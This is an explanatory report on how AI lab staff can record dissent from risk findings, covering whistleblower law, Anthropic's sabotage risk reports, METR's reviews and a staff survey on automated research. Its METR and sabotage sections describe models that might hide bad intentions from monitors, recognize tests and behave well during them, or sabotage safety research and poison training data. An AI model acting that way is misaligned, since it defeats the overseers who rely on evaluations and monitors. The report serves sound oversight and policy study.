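Finally, Microsoft and Meta require staff to write down the known weaknesses of their tests, Microsoft in its internal documentation and Meta in its public reports. Under either rule, there should be a written record that the model kept running out of time, even if Ruth never files a complaint.

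## What the law requires in California, New York and the European Union

Neither the law nor any of the seven companies' frameworks guarantees Ruth an answer on the merits. California protects staff who report a serious danger or a legal violation, and the European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. Ruth's disagreement about a threshold could fall under either law, but probably only if she claims more than she believes.

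### Whom California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It set rules on safety frameworks and added a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

The chapter protects "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, so someone like Ruth, who evaluates biological risks, should qualify. It is less clear which other staff do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition could cover a large share of a company's employees or only its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire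 them to test models.

Ruth must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows one of two things:

- a catastrophic risk from the company's work has put the public in "specific and substantial danger"
- the company has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, public reports, incidents or misleading statements

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

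Ruth may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The list includes managers but not journalists, so the two pages she gave her team lead might already count as a protected disclosure, depending on what she wrote.

She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she does not have to be right. Suppose she had written that the model would guide a novice through making a pathogen that could kill hundreds, and that the company planned to release the model without a filter. Her rerun might give her reasonable cause to believe that. But she actually wrote that the main test was unreliable and that the company should investigate in depth. Her employer could reply that this describes uncertainty, not a specific danger, so stating her doubts carefully may weaken her legal position.

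Her company's threshold also covers any model that gives a novice meaningful help, while the statute's definition refers to "expert-level assistance", so a model might cross the threshold without clearly creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. An employee who thinks a finding is too cautious has no danger to report.

Ruth has a stronger claim to legal protection if she can identify a broken rule. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so many reports of noncompliance are also reports of a legal violation. The institute concludes that California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a violation to the authorities, even one SB 53 does not cover. At Anthropic, a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework should count as a legal violation, but a breach of the voluntary RSP might not.

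SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Ruth's colleagues honestly and reasonably concluded that the model was below the threshold, publishing that conclusion would not violate the law, even if they were wrong.

### California's anonymous internal process

SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting these dangers and violations anonymously. A large frontier developer is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the institute could identify only OpenAI as one from public information, though Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the law.

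The company must send a monthly update to the person who made the report, covering the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. If Ruth reports three weeks before a launch, the model may be on sale before her first update arrives. The update doesn't have to address her argument, so "We have completed our review and taken no action" would probably be enough.

The rule on informing the leadership is stronger. At least once a quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. Read literally, this means they receive what Ruth reported and how the company responded, not just a count of cases. The company need not share this with an officer or director whom she accuses of wrongdoing. For a critic at OpenAI, this may be a surer route to the board than the Safety Advisory Group, if she can describe her objection as a danger or a violation.

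That proviso can leave an employee unprotected. Ruth may use the internal process if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or violation, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause". The institute points out that an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, and few people could have written one about forty rerun questions.

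If Ruth lost her job after a protected disclosure, she would have to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule favors employees. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence.

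A whistleblower's remedies are less certain. The institute expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages, but according to a critique in Tech Policy Press, the statute lacks compensatory and punitive damages and its remedies are ambiguous enough to cause further litigation. The institute puts the state's fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek.

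From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. It will not include concerns raised only within a company.

### The European code and "challenge of decisions"

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security chapter.

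Measure 8.3 of that chapter commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. It then gives seven examples of what indicates such a culture:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework clearly to staff
- the company allows "clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk"
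- staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to reach an unbiased view
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report
- the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find
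- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe

The example about challenging decisions fits Ruth's case better than anything in SB 53, since it does not require a breach or an imminent danger. It would also cover a colleague who thought a decision too cautious. But it is only an example in a list joined by "and/or", so a company could try to show a healthy culture in other ways. Samwald and colleagues attach no procedure to it, so a company could let Ruth make her case at a meeting and then change nothing.

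The survey may be the most useful of the seven, because it can help show why a hotline receives no reports. The code does not require a company to publish the results.

Measure 8.1, in the same chapter, is more specific about independence. The code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the executive who supports and monitors risk management, including risk assessments, is not also responsible for research or product development. Ruth's finding would then go to someone who is not responsible for the launch. Meta has not signed the code, but it would have difficulty meeting this condition because its Chief AI Officer supervises the director responsible for risk assessments.

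The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it believed the code restricted innovation.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's obligations. Signing does not prove compliance, but a signatory that ignored Measure 8.3 would weaken its own evidence of it. The measure does not give Ruth a claim she could take to court.

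The Commission's AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce compliance with these obligations since August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". A company with a poor risk culture can therefore probably expect such a dialogue before formal enforcement.

### Reporting a breach of the AI Act

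Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). Their protection against retaliation began on August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

The directive (text on EUR-Lex) defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose of the rules". A person may report reasonable suspicions, including of breaches that are very likely to occur. This wording is somewhat more favorable to Ruth than California's. She would not have to foresee 50 casualties, and she could argue that a biology test on which the model keeps running out of time defeats the purpose of assessing its risks. Her company would reply that the Act requires a proper assessment, not one that every evaluator agrees with. That reply would probably succeed if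 her colleagues had used a defensible method.

Timing is also a difficulty, because Ruth objects before the model goes on the market, and Article 2(8), in AGORA's copy of the Act, excludes research, testing and development at that stage. She could answer that the breach will happen on launch day, when the company releases the model without an adequate assessment. Her argument would be stronger once the company has set a launch date than during early testing.

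An employee's protection also depends on where she works. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that the EU directive's protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. An employee in California may report to the AI Office but does not get that protection. SB 53 doesn't clearly fill the gap, because its list of protected recipients does not mention foreign regulators.

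The AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for a dedicated channel because they thought existing whistleblower protections left a gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces their statement. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, can use the tool. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous.

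The tool may be more useful than the directive for an honest disagreement. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, reports that the AI Office also welcomes information about activities that could endanger health or public trust, and that it can assess a concern and give feedback even if no violation has occurred. Ruth might get something close to a specialist's second opinion, but probably too late to affect the launch. The office acknowledges a report within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, but it can take up to three months, or six in exceptional cases, to give feedback on what it has done.

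### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) gives Ruth no new protection. Earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and third-party audits, but the final act omits both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules.

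New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for the omission. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law already covers contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to one person. An evaluator in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California for reporting a danger that falls short of a catastrophe.

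The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or "failures to respond to substantial dangers", according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). If her chief executive turned down the deep dive, Ruth could describe that as a failure to respond. The bill would therefore help her more than SB 53 does, but it would not cover a mere difference of opinion, because she would still have to believe the danger was substantial.

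Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and then go to federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not make staff sign these rights away, according to a summary on Congress.wiki. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not cover outside evaluators who test models under contract or employees who report violations of state AI law.

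The bill has made little progress. Its sponsors introduced it on May 15, 2025, and in June 2026 the bill-tracking site Legisletter's page *S. 1792* showed no action beyond referral to a Senate committee. It was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress to strengthen it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Congress could also weaken California's existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so whether its whistleblower chapter stayed in force would depend on the wording Congress chose.

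### What companies must put on record

None of these laws requires a company to record dissent alongside a determination, but some require records that could preserve part of Ruth's objection.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to mention disagreement among its own evaluators. If it redacts part of a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. That rule would preserve Ruth's rerun only if the drafters had included it in the document and then redacted it.

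The European code requires more. A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and explain how staff drew out the model's abilities. Ruth has a good argument that her 31 correct answers out of 40 belong in the report. The company could withhold them from the AI Office only if national security law required it. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release.

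The Model Report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how input from independent external evaluators informed the decision. The code has no matching requirement for input from staff, such as Ruth's opinion that the model crosses the threshold. A signatory must also include any available reports from those evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If Ruth worked for an outside testing firm and put the same two pages in her report on the model, they would normally go to the regulator.

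## Whether published risk assessments disclose internal disagreement

No law discussed above requires a company to publish its staff's opinions of a risk assessment, but in October 2025 Anthropic voluntarily released a pilot risk report together with a critique signed by two of its employees. This is probably the fullest disclosure of internal disagreement by any of the seven companies. Anthropic's later reports have mostly disclosed less.

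### The pilot report and its internal critics

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage here means actions by a misaligned model that help bring about a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review, and METR wrote an external one.

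The internal reviewers were much better placed to criticize the report than Ruth would be. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that they had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and did their own analysis of many results, "basically writing a critique". They were assigned to do this, whereas Ruth would have to fit her two pages around her other work. An evaluator outside the team who disagreed with the report would have had to persuade the team to take up the point.

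Ziegler and Hubinger agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk. According to the authors, both reviews questioned parts of the argument and evidence and suggested improvements. Bowman said the internal team disagreed with "some of our framings" but agreed with the conclusion.

The authors largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but published anyway "rather than delaying to await consensus". This is a good precedent for dissenters, because a company that insists on consensus before publishing puts pressure on the last person who objects. The authors also said openly that they did not think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for them to agree on a precise probability.

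However, little depended on the outcome of the reviews, because Opus 4 had been on sale since May, it had not crossed the threshold that would have made such a report compulsory, and both reviews supported the main conclusion. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company would publish an internal review that rejected a risk assessment the week before a launch.

Anthropic also withheld a second internal critique, a report by its Stress-Testing team on the evidence the company had used to rule out a higher threshold for autonomy. The full text of the pilot (Anthropic, 2025) mentions this report, which was shared with METR but not with the public. The report concerned a formal finding, whereas the staff criticism that outsiders could read concerned a practice exercise.

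### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers graded each of the report's major claims on its reasoning, its evidence and whether they agreed with it. They agreed that Opus 4 contributed very little to catastrophic risk, but found at least one significant problem with both the reasoning and the evidence for that claim.

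METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so staff and monitors would probably notice a plot. METR replied that concealment might not require complex reasoning, because training could teach a model not to write such thoughts down. A model might also learn to recognize a test without reasoning about it, and then behave well during the test. METR thought this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests.

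METR also could not tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought current models might be capable of such sabotage if no precautions were taken. It still considered hidden misalignment in Opus 4 unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

Separate grades would also work for Ruth's dispute. Her team lead could agree that the model is below the threshold and still record a significant problem with the main test. A director would learn much more from those two entries than from a sentence saying that reviewers supported the finding.

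### How a disagreement can disappear before publication

The most benign reason for criticism to disappear from a review before publication is that the developer has fixed the problem. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop understates how much Anthropic changed, because some of the issues in the published version were new and Anthropic had also fixed problems that METR raised only in conversation.

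One of these exchanges corrected a factual mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR recorded the original answer in an appendix. If an employee had prompted the same correction, there might have been no public record of it.

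Revision can also obscure who first made a suggestion. An appendix to Anthropic's pilot report lists some of the possible improvements to the company's safeguards as projects "we have identified" while compiling the report. One was to monitor most internal use of the models automatically, which Anthropic thought could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten if the monitor could also step in. Readers cannot tell from the list whether a critic had been asking for this for months.

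Redaction can remove an objection or the facts needed to judge it. In the pilot, Anthropic removed details of how it filters data, trains models and conducts internal research, as well as some differences between its models. It marked each cut in the text and asked both review teams whether the cuts were appropriate. METR found them justified and fairly small. Only the cuts about differences between models were material to METR's assessment, and at METR's suggestion Anthropic described in general terms what it had left out.

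Anthropic also prepared a redacted version of the internal review and showed it to METR, but METR's published judgment is about the cuts to the main report. Outsiders therefore have less assurance about the cuts to the staff's criticism.

Summaries by the authors carry a different risk, because the people whose work was criticized decide how serious the criticism sounds. Bowman says that colleagues disagreed with "some of our framings", which could mean anything from a choice of words to a serious dispute about how a catastrophe might happen. Readers who doubt his summary of the pilot can read the review, but they have no such check when a company publishes only the summary.

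Finally, a company may be able to block an outside review. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, which gave Anthropic something close to a veto, at least over confidential material. METR says Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review as it was. METR considered the check reasonable and says the check did not affect its conclusions or tone.

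Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review, although METR could not publish the company's answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR's protection was also fairly weak, since it had only an "informal understanding" that Anthropic was checking for leaks and not approving conclusions about safety. A reviewer with much harsher findings would have had little to rely on if the company had called a damaging detail confidential, and readers might never have learned of the dispute.

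METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, and the company invited volunteers through its internal messaging system. METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's account and the company's. This is mildly reassuring about the facts, but it is almost no evidence of how many people disagreed with the conclusion.

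METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage. That answer would have been true even if several evaluators had thought the risk estimate was too low, because disagreeing with the estimate is not an allegation of noncompliance.

### The reviews that stayed private

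In 2026 Anthropic continued to have staff review its risk reports, but it does not appear to have published another full review by employees.

| Anthropic report | Review by staff | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Published | Published by METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | Draft shared with METR; no published version found | Two versions published by METR |
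| Risk report, February 2026 | Draft shared with METR; no published version found | Two versions published by METR, on automated research |
| Claude Mythos Preview risk report, 2026 | Comments on redactions planned; no published review found | Planned when the report came out |
| Risk report, August 2026 | No published staff review found; Claude's review included | The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested one |

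For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic again gave the Stress-Testing team and other technical employees access to the redacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February 11 version, discloses that METR received a draft of the team's review. The public can therefore learn that a staff review existed, but not what was in it.

METR's own opinion is much easier to follow. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 text and of a revised version it had received on March 3. The revised text was not yet public at that point, and METR said only that it expected the final version to be similar in content. It later reviewed the February risk report in the same way.

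METR found that the February risk report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a small staff survey. METR lists a draft internal review among the nonpublic evidence it received, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's own reviewers raised the same problem. This is a more important gap. Either executives approved the report despite a warning from their staff, or people inside and outside the company read similar evidence quite differently.

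METR (2026) promised another review if changes in the updated public version materially affected its opinion. Anthropic's staff reviewers have made no comparable public commitment and would presumably need the company's permission to keep one. Anthropic also redacted one entire appendix of the February report, so outsiders cannot judge any argument that depends on it.

When Anthropic published its risk report on Mythos Preview, it said it would ask the Stress-Testing team and external reviewers to comment on the redactions. This check is useful but narrow, because reviewers could agree with every redaction and still think Anthropic had underestimated the risk. Anthropic had also not yet asked for these comments, so the report's first readers had no reviewer's opinion to compare with the company's.

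There are reasonable explanations for publishing less. The pilot took about six months and required collecting information from hundreds of people, and Anthropic now has only a few months between risk reports. Reviewers may also be blunter when they write only for executives. But Anthropic could publish a review later, or publish a short, reviewer-approved summary of its main objections, and neither would need to take six months.

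### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic's August risk report, published on the 14th, included a critical review by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code. It asked the model to compare the draft with those records and point out anything misleading, missing or needlessly redacted. The review took 24 minutes.

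Claude began by noting its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports"
- a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the assessment relied, had failed repeatedly
- Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published an abstract version

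Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It published without resolving every issue, as it had with the pilot.

The review also disclosed that staff disagreed about Anthropic's decision in August to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Claude wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Most readers of a risk assessment learn less than this about how the company reached its rating.

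A model with broad access can do part of an internal reviewer's job quite well. It can compare a draft risk assessment with thousands of internal messages much faster than a person could, and point out where the published account is more positive than the private one. It also doesn't risk offending a manager or losing a promotion, although Anthropic trained it and chose its question and sources.

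Claude's review is a poor substitute for a statement by the people who disagreed. Readers learn that senior staff disagreed, but not how many took each side or which evidence they found decisive. The staff did not choose Claude to speak for them and may not have recognized their views in its summary. Claude could find only written objections, so it would miss a doubt that an evaluator raised in a meeting and then dropped. Employees who know that a model will search their messages for disagreement may also start arguing elsewhere.

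The review also covered only the misalignment assessment, so Ruth's objection about biological weapons would have fallen outside it. The biology section disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it has now changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low". If the staff comments on the February draft were public, outsiders could check whether anyone had asked about the platforms.

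The misalignment rating also shows that readers who see only the conclusion cannot tell why staff argued for it. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it was less certain than before. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was inclined to call the risk "medium" and found several of the company's arguments weaker than he had expected. The senior staff who argued for the higher rating may have shared some of his doubts, or may only have wanted to be cautious after recent security incidents. Claude's remark does not show which. Mowshowitz also thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust should at least request an external review next time.

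### What system cards leave out

Most people who look up a model's safety findings will read its system card, which is likely to include less of the internal disagreement. In the card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic summarizes the new misalignment rating in two sentences. It attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests and refers readers to the August report. The explanation is accurate, but someone who reads only the card would have no reason to suspect that senior staff had argued over the rating.

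A one-word rating is also easy to get wrong. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the alignment risk was "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the detailed section. This was most likely an ordinary drafting mistake. However, senior staff would soon dispute this same distinction, and nothing else in the changelog entry would help a reader tell whether the mismatch was a simple error or was left over from an earlier draft.

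OpenAI's safety overview for Astra likewise does not indicate whether the company's advisers disagreed. Outside evaluations do not necessarily reveal disagreement either. METR used a similar checklist of assumptions when it evaluated OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5, but such a checklist collects the company's official answer, which may hide a wide range of opinion among the people who know the evidence.

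Google's framework does not require staff objections to be recorded, so a Google DeepMind model card could give only the accepted finding and still be consistent with the framework, even if the evaluators were evenly split.

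## A staff survey used to rule out a capability threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic published a count of staff disagreement when it judged whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. It surveyed 16 employees. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and five gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

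### Why the decision came down to a survey

The threshold, AI R&D-4, came from version 2.2 of the RSP. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 called this a very high bar. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would also have to work reliably on long ones.

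Anthropic had built automated tests to show that its models were below the capability threshold, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to show this. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have been strong evidence that the model was under the threshold, and it scored 0.61. In another test, it made code run 427 times faster, well past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. It did so with an experimental scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Its best result with the standard scaffold was 190-fold, so it was unclear how much more the model could do with better tools.

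The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive therefore had to rely mainly on the survey and on staff impressions of the model. Anthropic admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it was unclear how far the model was from the threshold. These admissions are hard to reconcile with version 2.2, which required proof that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold.

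The finding changed little in practice. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard it already applied and to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway.

### Sixteen answers, then five conversations

Anthropic asked the 16 staff members whether better scaffolding and tooling could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic's earlier surveys, including one about the previous model, Opus 4.5, had focused on power users. This time it included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because power users' work might be unusually easy to automate.

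Of the five who did not choose "unlikely", three thought a replacement was likely with three months of improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it had barely raised their productivity. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

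Checking inconsistent answers is reasonable, and people could easily interpret "drop-in replacement" in different ways. Anthropic also published the original split of 11, three and two in the detailed part of the system card. But the card's summary gave the result as 0 of 16, and the February risk report stated only that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. Readers of the risk report had to follow a reference to the system card to learn that anyone had answered differently.

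Anthropic did not need a unanimous result. It had set no passing number in advance, and it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of the company's research areas. Staff answered for their own areas, so an employee whose work was easy to automate could have correctly said yes even if the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic could have reported five dissenting answers and explained why they did not change its conclusion.

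### The respondent who never answered

METR, the outside reviewer of the risk report's section on automated research, obtained the survey questions and summaries of the five follow-ups. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly told Anthropic that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to set the original answer aside, but it does not establish whether this person thought the model was below the threshold. METR concluded that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

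METR proposed a more accurate description, which was that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance that the model meets the threshold below 50 percent. This also fixes a second problem with the original sentence. The phrase "none of the participants believed" is technically true of someone who sees a 45 percent chance, but it makes that person sound much more confident that the model falls short than they are.

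In its original review, METR rated the miscount a significant issue. It dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The survey had also asked about modest improvements to scaffolding, but the report left out the word "modest", which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to add it. It is unclear whether Anthropic made either change. A copy of the report on Anthropic's website has the original wording in both places.

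METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It classed this as a minor issue and had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. If Ruth had been one of the two who answered "already possible", she would have received a direct message about an answer that stood in the way of the finding. If she then changed her answer, a summary might well not show whether she did so because the colleague clarified the question or because she did not want to be the last holdout.

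### METR's other criticisms

The answer options troubled METR more than the follow-up did. All 16 employees would have answered "unlikely" whether they thought the chance of a replacement within three months was 1 percent or 49 percent. Anthropic was using the survey to support a conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR considered a range from zero to 50 percent far too wide for that.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well. Its randomized trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity had given it reason to distrust people's reports of AI's effect on their work. It was especially skeptical when people who had not used a model much estimated what it could do at its best. Anthropic acknowledged in the risk report that the survey covered some use of earlier versions of the model.

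The survey also had smaller problems. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the next safety level, and its introduction described staff answers as a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do. It also considered 16 responses a small sample.

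METR raised two further objections that would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for automation in other dangerous fields, and METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing researchers. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, progress might speed up enough to be dangerous.

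METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. This outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its determination in February. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal evidence, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

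In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz reacted to the use of an employee survey with "Yikes". He still thought the release was correct, but he also thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model.

### What happens when only the dissenters are asked again

A follow-up like Anthropic's can lower the number of dissenters but cannot raise it, even if nobody applies pressure and each person's second answer is more accurate than their first.

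Suppose a share *d* of the five high answers would change to "unlikely" after a clarifying conversation, and a share *u* of the 11 low answers would change the other way. The company should expect 5 × (1 − *d*) high answers if it asks only the five again, and 5 × (1 − *d*) + 11 × *u* if it asks everyone again.

| Assumed changes of mind | High answers at first | After asking only the five | After asking all 16 |
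|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each group | 5 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 80% of the five, 10% of the 11 | 5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| All of the five, none of the 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, staff are equally likely to change their minds in either direction. Asking everyone again raises the expected number of dissenters from five to about six, while asking only the dissenters lowers it to four. The two methods give the same result only if none of the other 11 would have changed their answer.

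Most of the 11 would probably have stood by their answers. Staff reported that the model lacked judgment, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases, which fits with "unlikely". But some could have made the opposite mistake to the one Anthropic found among the five, perhaps by forgetting to allow for three months of improvements or by imagining a more senior researcher. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. Any employee who reported a gain near the top of that range and still answered "unlikely" would also have been worth questioning, but Anthropic did not disclose whether there was one.

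The fairest method would have been to send all 16 respondents the same clarification, ask them to answer again in writing, and publish both sets of answers. That would have meant 11 more messages. If there was no time for this, Anthropic could have stated, wherever it gave the result, that five respondents first gave high answers, that four of them later changed their answers and one was left unresolved, and that it did not ask the other 11 again. The count would still have been biased, but readers could have allowed for the bias.

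### Mythos Preview and later models

In its next survey, in April, Anthropic asked 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, a significantly more capable model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic published the minority answers without contacting the people who gave them, but said it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6. Those earlier follow-ups were only with dissenters, and repeating that approach could hardly have raised the numbers.

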